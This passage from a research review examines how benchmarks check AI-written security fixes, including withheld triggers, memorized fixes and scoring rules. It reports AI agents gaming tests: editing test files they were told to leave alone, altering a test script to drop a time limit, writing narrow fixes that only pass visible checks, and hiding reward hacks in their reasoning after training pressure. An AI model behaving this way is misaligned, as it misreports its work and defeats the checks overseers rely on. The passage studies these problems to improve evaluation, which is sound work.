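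| Protection against memorization | Older flaws in newer, altered code; no web access | No CVE number or web access |
| Main score | Share of flaws where the fix passes every check | Average share of triggers blocked per flaw |

### Separating and confirming the triggers

*ContraFix* (2026) describes a repair system that tests each candidate fix on the original trigger and on any available variants that cause the same crash. If the fix fails, the fixer receives its changes and the error messages, then tries again. This is a sensible way to improve a fix, but the variants can no longer provide an independent score because the fixer can keep adjusting the code until none of them causes the crash.

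Iranmanesh and colleagues also let their fixer learn from triggers made during a run, but they score its fixes on a different set of triggers. They finalized that set before scoring any fixes, and they add it to the test environment only after the repair has ended. The reviewers who can reject a fix don't see the scoring triggers either. One of the earlier repair systems they tested needs a crashing input to start, so they gave it the one that already came with each flaw.

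A withheld trigger also has to test the right flaw. Both benchmarks therefore check that a trigger works on the vulnerable program and fails after the reference fix, although VulnRepairBench keeps triggers that still work after it as a second group. The reference program that Zhao and colleagues used in SpecBench serves a similar purpose.

*PoCo* (Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many bad triggers this check can catch. Andersson and colleagues had an AI agent write exploits for 23 flaws that auditors had found in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Across three models, the agent produced 50 exploits that compiled and passed their own checks on the vulnerable code. When the researchers ran these exploits on the developers' patched versions, the patches stopped 32, 12 still worked, and 6 no longer compiled.

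Some of the 12 did not test the reported flaw. One demonstrated a rounding error in a calculation separate from the contract, so patching the contract made no difference. For another flaw, all three models wrote exploits for a problem that the description did not mention. A simpler set-up, included for comparison, produced an exploit that attacked its own rewritten copy of a contract instead of the original.

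Andersson and colleagues point out two risks in relying on the developers' patch. If the patch is incomplete, a sound exploit may still work on the patched program, and the check will wrongly reject it. The check can also wrongly accept an exploit that never reaches the flaw. For example, an exploit might complete only the first step of a two-step attack, and the patch might happen to block that step. To reduce these risks, they chose patches that the projects had adopted and changed only the vulnerable area. They found neither error in the cases they reviewed by hand, including six exploits they compared with the auditors' own.

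A held-out test is too easy if it includes only triggers that the reference fix blocks, because a new fix can't lose points for having the same gaps as the reference fix. VulnRepairBench would have lost 66 triggers this way if it had not scored them separately. A test can also be unfair if it includes a trigger that the developers blocked with an unrelated change, because a fixer could repair the flaw properly and still fail on that trigger.

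Wu and colleagues add a third step when they check AI-written fixes. The trigger must work on the original program, fail after the fix, and work again when they remove the fix. The last step helps rule out other reasons for the trigger's failure, such as a broken test environment. All 23 fixes passed, but 12 were for flaws in two exercises, not in independent software. Each trigger had also guided its fix, so the result shows only that each fix blocks the demonstrated attack.

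### Auditing the reference fix

The before-and-after check can't detect a bad reference fix. The Skia commit that left the overflow in place would have passed, because the trigger crashed the program before the commit but not after it. Shen and colleagues caught such cases by reading every reference fix. Trimming the fixes also reduces the chance that a trigger fails for an unrelated reason, the second risk Andersson and colleagues describe.

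Both benchmarks use the reference fix to decide how the program should behave, not what the code should look like. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) lists direct comparison with the developers' code as another common way to validate a patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues object that patches with very different code can block similar attacks, while patches with similar code can behave differently on untested paths.

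### Choosing varied triggers

A set of triggers tests a fix more thoroughly if it includes more than one kind of variant, so PatchBench used two fuzzers. A fuzzer that starts from a single crashing input may stop at once or behave as though it had no input. For the wider-ranging fuzzer, Shen and colleagues therefore expanded the trigger into a set of up to ten inputs, and they let the fuzzer continue after each crash so that one run could collect several triggers. But both fuzzers run the same part of the program and keep only inputs that cause the reported crash, so they are unlikely to find the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

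People can write more varied triggers, for example by using a different encoding or entering the program at a different point, but this takes a lot of work. In VulnRepairBench, 21 of the 101 CVEs have only one trigger in the group that the official fix blocks, so the main score for those CVEs depends on a single attack.

### Broken runs and altered test files

VulnRepairBench excludes inconclusive runs from a fix's score. P2Patch is stricter during repair. It accepts a fix only if every trigger from the run conclusively fails to reproduce the vulnerability, so a broken build never counts as a repair.

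A sound fix can also cause an inconclusive result. The six smart-contract exploits that no longer compiled all concerned two flaws in one project, PoolTogether. Its developers had changed which inputs certain functions accept, and the exploits still passed the old ones. Andersson and colleagues checked all six by hand and judged them correct. Excluding the six would have left no exploits for those two flaws.

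Sometimes a project's own tests would reject even a correct fix. One test script for coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands, passes only if an exact number of failures occurs, and the unpatched program did not produce that number in Iranmanesh and colleagues' environment. The repair system PatchAgent relied on this script, so it would have rejected every fix for the flaw it was meant to repair. The team therefore excluded that flaw from PatchAgent's results instead of counting it as a failure.

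A fixer that can edit the test files could delete or disable a trigger. P2Patch reverses such changes. It also reverses the attacker's changes to the program, because an attacker that could weaken the program would easily find bypasses. PatchBench instructs agents not to change test files unless the change relates directly to the fix. Instructions alone may not be enough, since agents in ImpossibleBench sometimes edited tests they had been told not to change.

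The source code may also reveal the answer, for instance if its version history includes the official fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* recommends that researchers report where the code came from, how they cleaned it, the exact prompts, the agent's tools and network access, and what counted as a pass.

### Checking that the program still works

A fix that deletes a feature can block every trigger, so both benchmarks also check legitimate behaviour. This takes several kinds of test, because checking only for new memory errors would have missed most of the wrong behaviour in PatchBench. Across its 11 agents, the patched program handled the harmless inputs without memory errors in an average of 95.7% of tasks, but passed the required project tests in only 79.9% and produced the right output in 75.5%.

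To compare outputs, testers need inputs that the program accepts, and fuzzing may not produce any. The chemistry library RDKit would have rejected all the fuzzed inputs as invalid molecule files, so a good fix and a bad one would have given the same error. Shen and colleagues added the minimum that RDKit needs to read each input, so that the program could produce a result they could compare.

Both groups also avoid penalizing a fix for failures it did not cause. PatchBench ignores project tests that the reference version fails, and Iranmanesh and colleagues check whether a failed test also fails in a fresh run on the unmodified program before counting it against the fix. Their reviewers then look for problems the tests may miss, such as a weakened security check or a change to the build system. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes developers' tests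 as a stronger check than rerunning the trigger, but treats a pass as a sign that the fix matches the developers' intentions, not proof that it is correct.

### Memorized fixes

None of these checks would catch a model that remembered the official fix. Most benchmarks use flaws with public fixes, which a model may have seen in training. A copy of the official fix would pass every test based on it without showing that the model can repair an unfamiliar flaw.

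Shen and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in the older benchmark SEC-bench. They needed a new way to compare patches, because an ordinary text comparison can mislead. To fix a flaw in the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed a nearby loop, so much of the text did not match. Two patches can also share most of their text but do opposite things, if one adds a line that the other removes.

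Their measure, DiffBLEU, scores the similarity of two patches from 0 to 1. It ignores comments and the exact content of messages and numbers, and it never matches an added line with a removed one. The score combines four comparisons:

- How many short sequences of code in the new patch also appear in the developers' patch (30% of the score).
- The same comparison with more weight on the programming language's own keywords, such as "if" and "while" (30%).
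- How closely the branches and loops around the two changes match in structure (20%).
- How closely the two versions match in the way values pass between variables (20%).

Shen and colleagues treated any patch that scored above 0.75 as memorized. To set this cut-off, three researchers judged whether each of 100 AI-written patches was substantially similar to the developers' version. In another set of 100 patches, the researchers judged every patch above the cut-off to be substantially similar, but only 1.1% of the rest.

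Three models then wrote patches in two settings. In the first, a model saw the sanitizer's report and the code the developers had changed, and wrote its patch without running anything. In the second, it worked as an agent with the whole program, the trigger and the tools to test its patch.

| Model and agent | Patches above the cut-off, model alone | Patches above the cut-off, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
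| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the developers' fix. But an agent can also explore the program and test its work, so it may arrive at the same fix independently more often. Many memory errors have an obvious repair, such as checking a length before copying data. The researchers' judgments show that DiffBLEU measures similarity between patches well, but they don't establish what caused the similarity. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace a patch to a model's training data, which is private. The 25% is therefore better read as the share of fixes that closely matched the developers' own than as the share that models had memorized. It could also miss fixes that a model remembered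 but wrote differently.

Other evidence is mixed. *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports that none of its agent's 298 patches for SEC-bench exactly matched the developers' version. On average, about 12% of the lines in either patch appeared in both, and the paper concludes that the agent wrote new repairs. But comparing whole lines would miss much of the similarity in a case like OpenEXR, and a low average can hide a minority of near copies. *BenchChecker* (2026) cites research in which several models often named the right file to change on a general programming benchmark without seeing how the project's files were organized, which suggests some memory of the projects. The paper also cites security benchmarks on which a model's training cutoff made only a limited difference.

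Memorization alone is also unlikely to explain high scores. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* notes that many fixes stop the trigger but fail the developers' tests, while exact copies of the official fix should generally stop the trigger and pass the tests.

Shen and colleagues changed the code around each flaw in PatchBench so that an agent that remembered the original fix could not apply it word for word. They first reversed the developers' fix to get a change that puts the flaw back. They then searched the project's later history for the newest version where, with this change applied, the program built, the trigger caused the original error and the developers' fix stopped it. Finally, they rewrote the code at the site of the fix without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function.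 If a rewrite broke the program, they repaired it by hand.

On PatchBench, the share of patches above the cut-off fell to 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The alterations probably explain part of this drop. The choice of flaws also contributes, because agents often edit the wrong place when a flaw's cause is away from where the program crashes. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different code from the reference fix. A model could still remember the idea behind a fix and adapt it to the altered code.

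The AI Cyber Challenge avoided public fixes by having experts write its flaws, which is expensive. VulnRepairBench uses public flaws, so memorization may raise all its scores. Memorization is less likely to explain the gain from repeated attacks, because the same model also produced the one-pass fixes. Any published benchmark may also end up in later models' training data. Shen and colleagues suggest applying their method to newly discovered flaws to keep producing unfamiliar tasks.

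### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with sound triggers, a benchmark's result depends on how it combines them. Iranmanesh and colleagues report three scores for the same fixes by Claude Haiku 4.5, all based on triggers that the official fix blocks.

| Scoring rule | One pass | With repeated attacks | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each flaw's coverage | 78.1% | 84.7% | On average, how much of a flaw's known set of attacks does the fix block? |
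| All triggers pooled | 71.0% | 78.1% | What share of all the collected attacks do the fixes block? |
| Flaws with every trigger blocked | 65 of 101 (64%) | 76 of 101 (75%) | How often does a fix block every known attack? |

Unlike the average, the pooled score gives more weight to flaws with more triggers. The one-pass fixes blocked 230 of the 324 triggers. Of the 94 that still worked, 27 came from three flaws, one each in Spring Boot Admin, the text-processing library Commons Text and the wiki program JSPWiki. Removing the Spring Boot Admin flaw, which accounts for 14 of those 27, would raise the pooled score from 71.0% to 74.2%, but the average only from 78.1% to 78.9%.

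Repeated attacks improved the result under all three rules. Comparing the pooled score with repeated attacks to the one-pass average hides this improvement, because both happen to be 78.1%.

The third rule comes closest to what users need to know, since an attacker needs only one working path. But it gets stricter as the number of triggers grows. The one-pass fixes fully covered 19 of the 21 flaws with a single trigger (90%) and 46 of the 80 flaws with more than one (58%). Flaws with more triggers may also be harder to fix, which could explain part of the difference.

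Near-duplicate triggers can distort the other two rules. Ten of the 66 triggers that survive an official fix concern one gap shared by two Yamcs CVEs. A pooled score counts that gap ten times, and an average by CVE counts it twice. PatchBench is less affected because a fix must stop every trigger. If one guard stops 30 similar triggers, they count no more than a single trigger would.

A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring flaws that a system fails to repair. VulnRepairBench scores these flaws as zero, which keeps a system from raising its average by fixing only the easy ones. But a score such as GPT-5.6-luna's then reflects both how often the system completed a fix and how good its fixes were.

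## What a withheld trigger cannot show

A benchmark can accept a fix that leaves the flaw partly open, even if it uses varied triggers, a checked reference fix and tests of normal behaviour. When it correctly rejects a fix, the result doesn't show why the fixer got it wrong.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Shen and colleagues reviewed fixes by Codex and Atlantis that passed every check in PatchBench. They found that 7.1% of Codex's fixes and 6.8% of Atlantis's left the root cause partly unfixed. That is about nine fixes for Codex and seven for Atlantis. Removing them would lower Codex's share of solved tasks from 59.2% to about 55%, and Atlantis's from 48.4% to about 45%.

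Unlike most of the failed fixes in PatchBench, which did too little, these changed too much. They altered the program's state around the flaw in ways that none of the test inputs exercised. Shen and colleagues attribute the fact that the tests missed these errors to the limited set of inputs they used, since fuzzing cannot cover every relevant path through a program.

A larger set of triggers would help, but no finite set can prove that a fix is complete. For any such set, someone could write a fix that recognises exactly those inputs, rejects them and changes nothing else. A fix can therefore block every trigger and leave the flaw almost entirely open. Withholding the triggers makes that kind of fix very unlikely, because the fixer can't list inputs it has never seen. But a guard in the wrong place may still happen to block them all without closing the flaw.

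Statistics could set a limit on what remains if the triggers were a random sample of all possible attacks. If a share p of attacks still worked, the chance that a fix would block all n attacks in the sample is:

chance of passing = (1 − p)ⁿ

For each flaw, VulnRepairBench has an average of about three triggers that the official fix blocks. A fix that still let through 63% of all attacks would have a 5% chance of blocking three chosen at random. With 33 triggers, the median from PatchBench's directed fuzzing, a fix that let through about 9% would have the same chance of blocking them all. Neither benchmark's triggers are a random sample, though, because people write the attacks they can think of and a fuzzer makes changes to one known input. An attacker also needs only one attack that works, so even a small remaining share could matter.

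Iranmanesh and colleagues describe their result as "a testing claim rather than a formal proof". When their attacker finds no further bypass within its budget, one may still exist.

### Gaps that one search method shares

Triggers from a single search method tend to miss the same things. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 57 symptom fixes survived 12 hours of fuzzing. These were 34 of Codex's 153 surviving patches (22%) and 23 of Kumushi's 152 (15%).

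One of these patches was for libxml2, a library that reads XML documents. When libxml2 fails to enlarge a block of memory, it halts and moves its reading position to a one-byte placeholder. Another function may then move the position back by one, to just before the placeholder, where the program reads memory it should not. Codex added checks for whether the parser had reached its "finished" state. Kumushi changed the same step so that the position can never move back past the start, whatever state the parser is in.

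Both patches survived the fuzzed triggers, although one was more thorough than the other. Wang and colleagues classed Codex's patch as a symptom fix because the parser might reach the faulty step before it enters the finished state. They explain this gap from the code but do not give an input that reaches it.

Shen and colleagues suggest adding symbolic execution, which works out an input that satisfies the conditions along a path through a program. This can reach paths that random changes would almost never hit, but it is hard to use on real software. When Wang and colleagues ran the repair system LoopRepair, its symbolic execution tool compiled for 68 of 178 flaws and produced usable output for only 5.

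### Flaws with no visible effect

Tests that rely on sanitizers miss flaws that don't crash a program. A fix can even make a flaw undetectable by these tests, as the agent's mruby guard did when it turned some crashes into wrong results.

VulnRepairBench's hand-written triggers cover some of these flaws, but only those whose harmful effects can be observed in the test environment. Iranmanesh and colleagues state this as an assumption of their method. For example, a flaw that leaks a password through tiny differences in response time would be much harder to include than one that writes a file in the wrong directory. Scores on either benchmark therefore provide little evidence about how well an agent repairs flaws whose effects are hard to observe.

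Testing is harder still outside a benchmark, because a newly discovered flaw has no reference fix. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead. They acknowledge that this is a weaker check, since a correct fix may deliberately change what the program does.

### Several explanations for the same patch

A withheld trigger that still works shows that the fix is incomplete, but it may not show why. Suppose an agent adds a length check where the program crashed and leaves the root cause alone. It could have submitted the same patch because it didn't understand the flaw, because it stopped looking once the visible trigger no longer worked, or because it knew the check was inadequate but would pass.

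Kumushi's prompt included guidelines on what makes a good fix, but Codex received none in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Some of Codex's guards at the crash site may therefore have been a reasonable response to a task that required little more.

How strongly a failure suggests gaming depends on how often honest fixes fail. Suppose 5% of an agent's fixes are attempts to game the test, and 90% of those fail a withheld trigger. If 20% of its honest fixes also fail, then 1,000 fixes would include 45 failures from gaming and 190 from honest fixes, so gaming would account for only 19% of the failures. If just 5% of the honest fixes failed, gaming would account for about 49%. The same test result would therefore be much stronger evidence of gaming for a skilled agent, whose honest fixes rarely fail, than for a weak one.

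### Why developers are a poor baseline

Using human developers' failure rate as the honest rate doesn't show how much of the agents' higher failure rate is gaming, or even how much worse the agents are. Public records suggest that roughly 2.6% to 7% of human fixes are incomplete, while about 21% of the AI-written fixes that stopped the original trigger in PatchBench failed a withheld one.

The figures come from very different kinds of search. Public records include a gap only if someone found and reported it, whereas PatchBench tested every fix. Some developers' fixes also get more attention than others, which may explain why fixes for exploited flaws are found broken more often, as Markovic reports. Iranmanesh and colleagues found candidate gaps in 40 of 101 official fixes. Their sample wasn't random, but the result also suggests that a low reported rate may partly reflect a lack of searching.

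Developers also work under different incentives from agents. They may need to protect users quickly, avoid breaking other software and keep several versions working. They may release a partial fix on purpose and finish it later. But they usually have to maintain the code afterwards, and a second public vulnerability can embarrass them. An agent in PatchBench has a spending limit, one task and a command that reports whether the visible trigger still works. These differences could make either group more careful, and the studies of incomplete fixes do not measure their effect.

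Neither the benchmarks nor Wang and colleagues' study can supply a human rate. VulnRepairBench's main score counts only triggers that the official fix blocks, so the official fix always passes. PatchBench doesn't score the developers' original patches. Shen and colleagues curated its reference fixes by hand, after discarding tasks in which the developers' patch had missed the root cause. In Wang and colleagues' study, experts graded only the AI-written patches.

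The closest comparison is probably the early experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which students' repairs generalised no better than those of automatic tools. The students were beginners working on very short programs, so the result may not apply to professional developers.

Records of human fixes are still useful as examples of honest failure. The developers of plexus-utils and FreeType wrote checks that looked sensible but left a gap, and there is no sign that they were trying to fool anyone. A similar mistake by an agent is therefore only weak evidence of gaming, though it isn't evidence of innocence either, because an agent trying to pass with little work might write the same check.

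### What judges can infer from code

A judge can read both the patch and its test results. In EvilGenie, language-model judges mostly agreed with human reviewers on clear contest problems, but some of their errors show that code can be misleading without its context.

The tests for one problem required each answer to have a particular number of decimal places, but the number followed no consistent rule. An agent calculated the answer, compared it with a list of known test answers and printed it in the expected format. GPT-5 flagged the code, which looked like a table of stored answers. Gabor and colleagues disagreed because the agent had solved the problem and had stored only the arbitrary formatting.

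Another problem had a test that expected a wrong answer. GPT-5, the judge, failed to flag code that Gabor and colleagues considered reward hacking. It had not seen the tests, so it could have mistaken a deliberate attempt to match the wrong answer for an ordinary error.

Automatic judges and withheld tests can also give different rates. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4 on coding tasks prone to reward hacking. The model failed withheld tests on 5% of the tasks, while an automatic classifier flagged 14%. The classifier may have found hacks that the tests missed or raised false alarms. Anthropic did not publish the accuracy data that would help decide which.

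Human experts disagree too, even on the simpler question of whether a patch fixes the root cause. In Wang and colleagues' study, pairs of experts agreed on average 81% of the time about Codex's patches and 86% about Kumushi's. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.57 and 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues think these values are low mainly because most patches were root-cause fixes, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Still, it would probably be harder to judge why an agent wrote a patch than to judge what the code does, as these experts did.

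### What work records add

A record of an agent's searches, edits and commands can rule out some explanations for a failure. Wang and colleagues studied 24 flaws that the repair system PatchAgent had failed to fix in ten separate attempts. A score would show the same failure in all 24 cases, but PatchAgent failed in three different ways. For nine flaws, it never found or examined the place where the developers had made their fix. For another nine, it looked at the right line and then edited something else. For the other six, it kept working on the right line but could not write a patch that both compiled and stopped the crash.

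The record of a repair to libsndfile, a library for audio files, is harder to interpret. One audio format stores sound in blocks, and the program assumes that the data in each block divides evenly into groups. A malformed file that breaks this assumption can make the program write past the end of its memory. Codex wrote down the right check: reject any file whose blocks do not divide evenly. After reading more of the code, it dropped that check, kept a simpler one for the minimum block size, and added checks to the individual writes where the crash occurred.

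Wang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant code distracted Codex from the right solution. This is plausible, and the record shows that Codex had identified the right check. But the record would look much the same if Codex had decided that the guards were enough to pass.

Kumushi also added a guard at the crash site when it tried to repair another mruby flaw that, like the earlier example, began in the compiler. Its patch was weak because none of its methods could trace the crash back to the compiler, even though it was designed to find root causes. Codex wrote a small tool to display the compiler's output, found that an instruction had shifted by one byte, and fixed the cause. This extra work shows that the guards Codex added elsewhere do not reflect a fixed habit.

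Some actions look more suspicious than they are. In EvilGenie, Gemini several times deleted the test script after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini did this because it was trained to clean up temporary files, and they did not count it as reward hacking. They did count a case in which Gemini changed the script after a failed attempt. In its written reasoning, Gemini blamed a problem with how the script handled input and output, but its change also removed the time limit. The final program was correct and worked with the original script, so the case remains debatable even with the code, actions and reasoning available.

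### Why silence is weak evidence of honesty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. An agent's statement that it will store the test answers because it can't solve the problem is good evidence of gaming. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests.

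Training can make such omissions more common. Google analysed one training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

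In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how often released models hide shortcuts. But anyone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end.

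### When models train on a benchmark

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check it, but also makes its withheld triggers available to anyone training a model. Shen and colleagues have released PatchBench, and Iranmanesh and colleagues VulnRepairBench, so a later model might train on the benchmarks' reference fixes, their triggers or discussions of them. Blocking web access during the test would not remove what the model had already learned.

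The simplest problem is that the model may remember a fix. A developer could also train a model to pass the benchmark's checks, including the withheld triggers, which could raise its score without a similar improvement on unfamiliar flaws. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this had happened, because companies rarely disclose exactly what their models were trained on.

Shen and colleagues reply that researchers can keep turning newly discovered flaws into tasks with altered code. This should work better than keeping the same tasks indefinitely, but people would have to inspect each new reference fix and repair any alterations that break the program. Scores from different years would also be harder to compare, because newer tasks might be easier or harder than the old ones.

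Iranmanesh and colleagues reply that they used the same model with and without repeated attacks, so memory is less likely to explain the gain. This is a good but incomplete defence of that comparison, because only the version with repeated attacks includes an attacker, and remembering a published exploit could give that version an advantage over the one-pass version. The argument is less useful for comparing different models, which may have seen different flaws in training.

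A fixed benchmark can become less informative even if no model trains on it. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models gamed EvilGenie's tests less often than its older ones. The newer models could also solve more of the problems, so gaming the tests was less often useful. Gabor and colleagues therefore can't rule out that reward hacking now happens on harder tasks instead.
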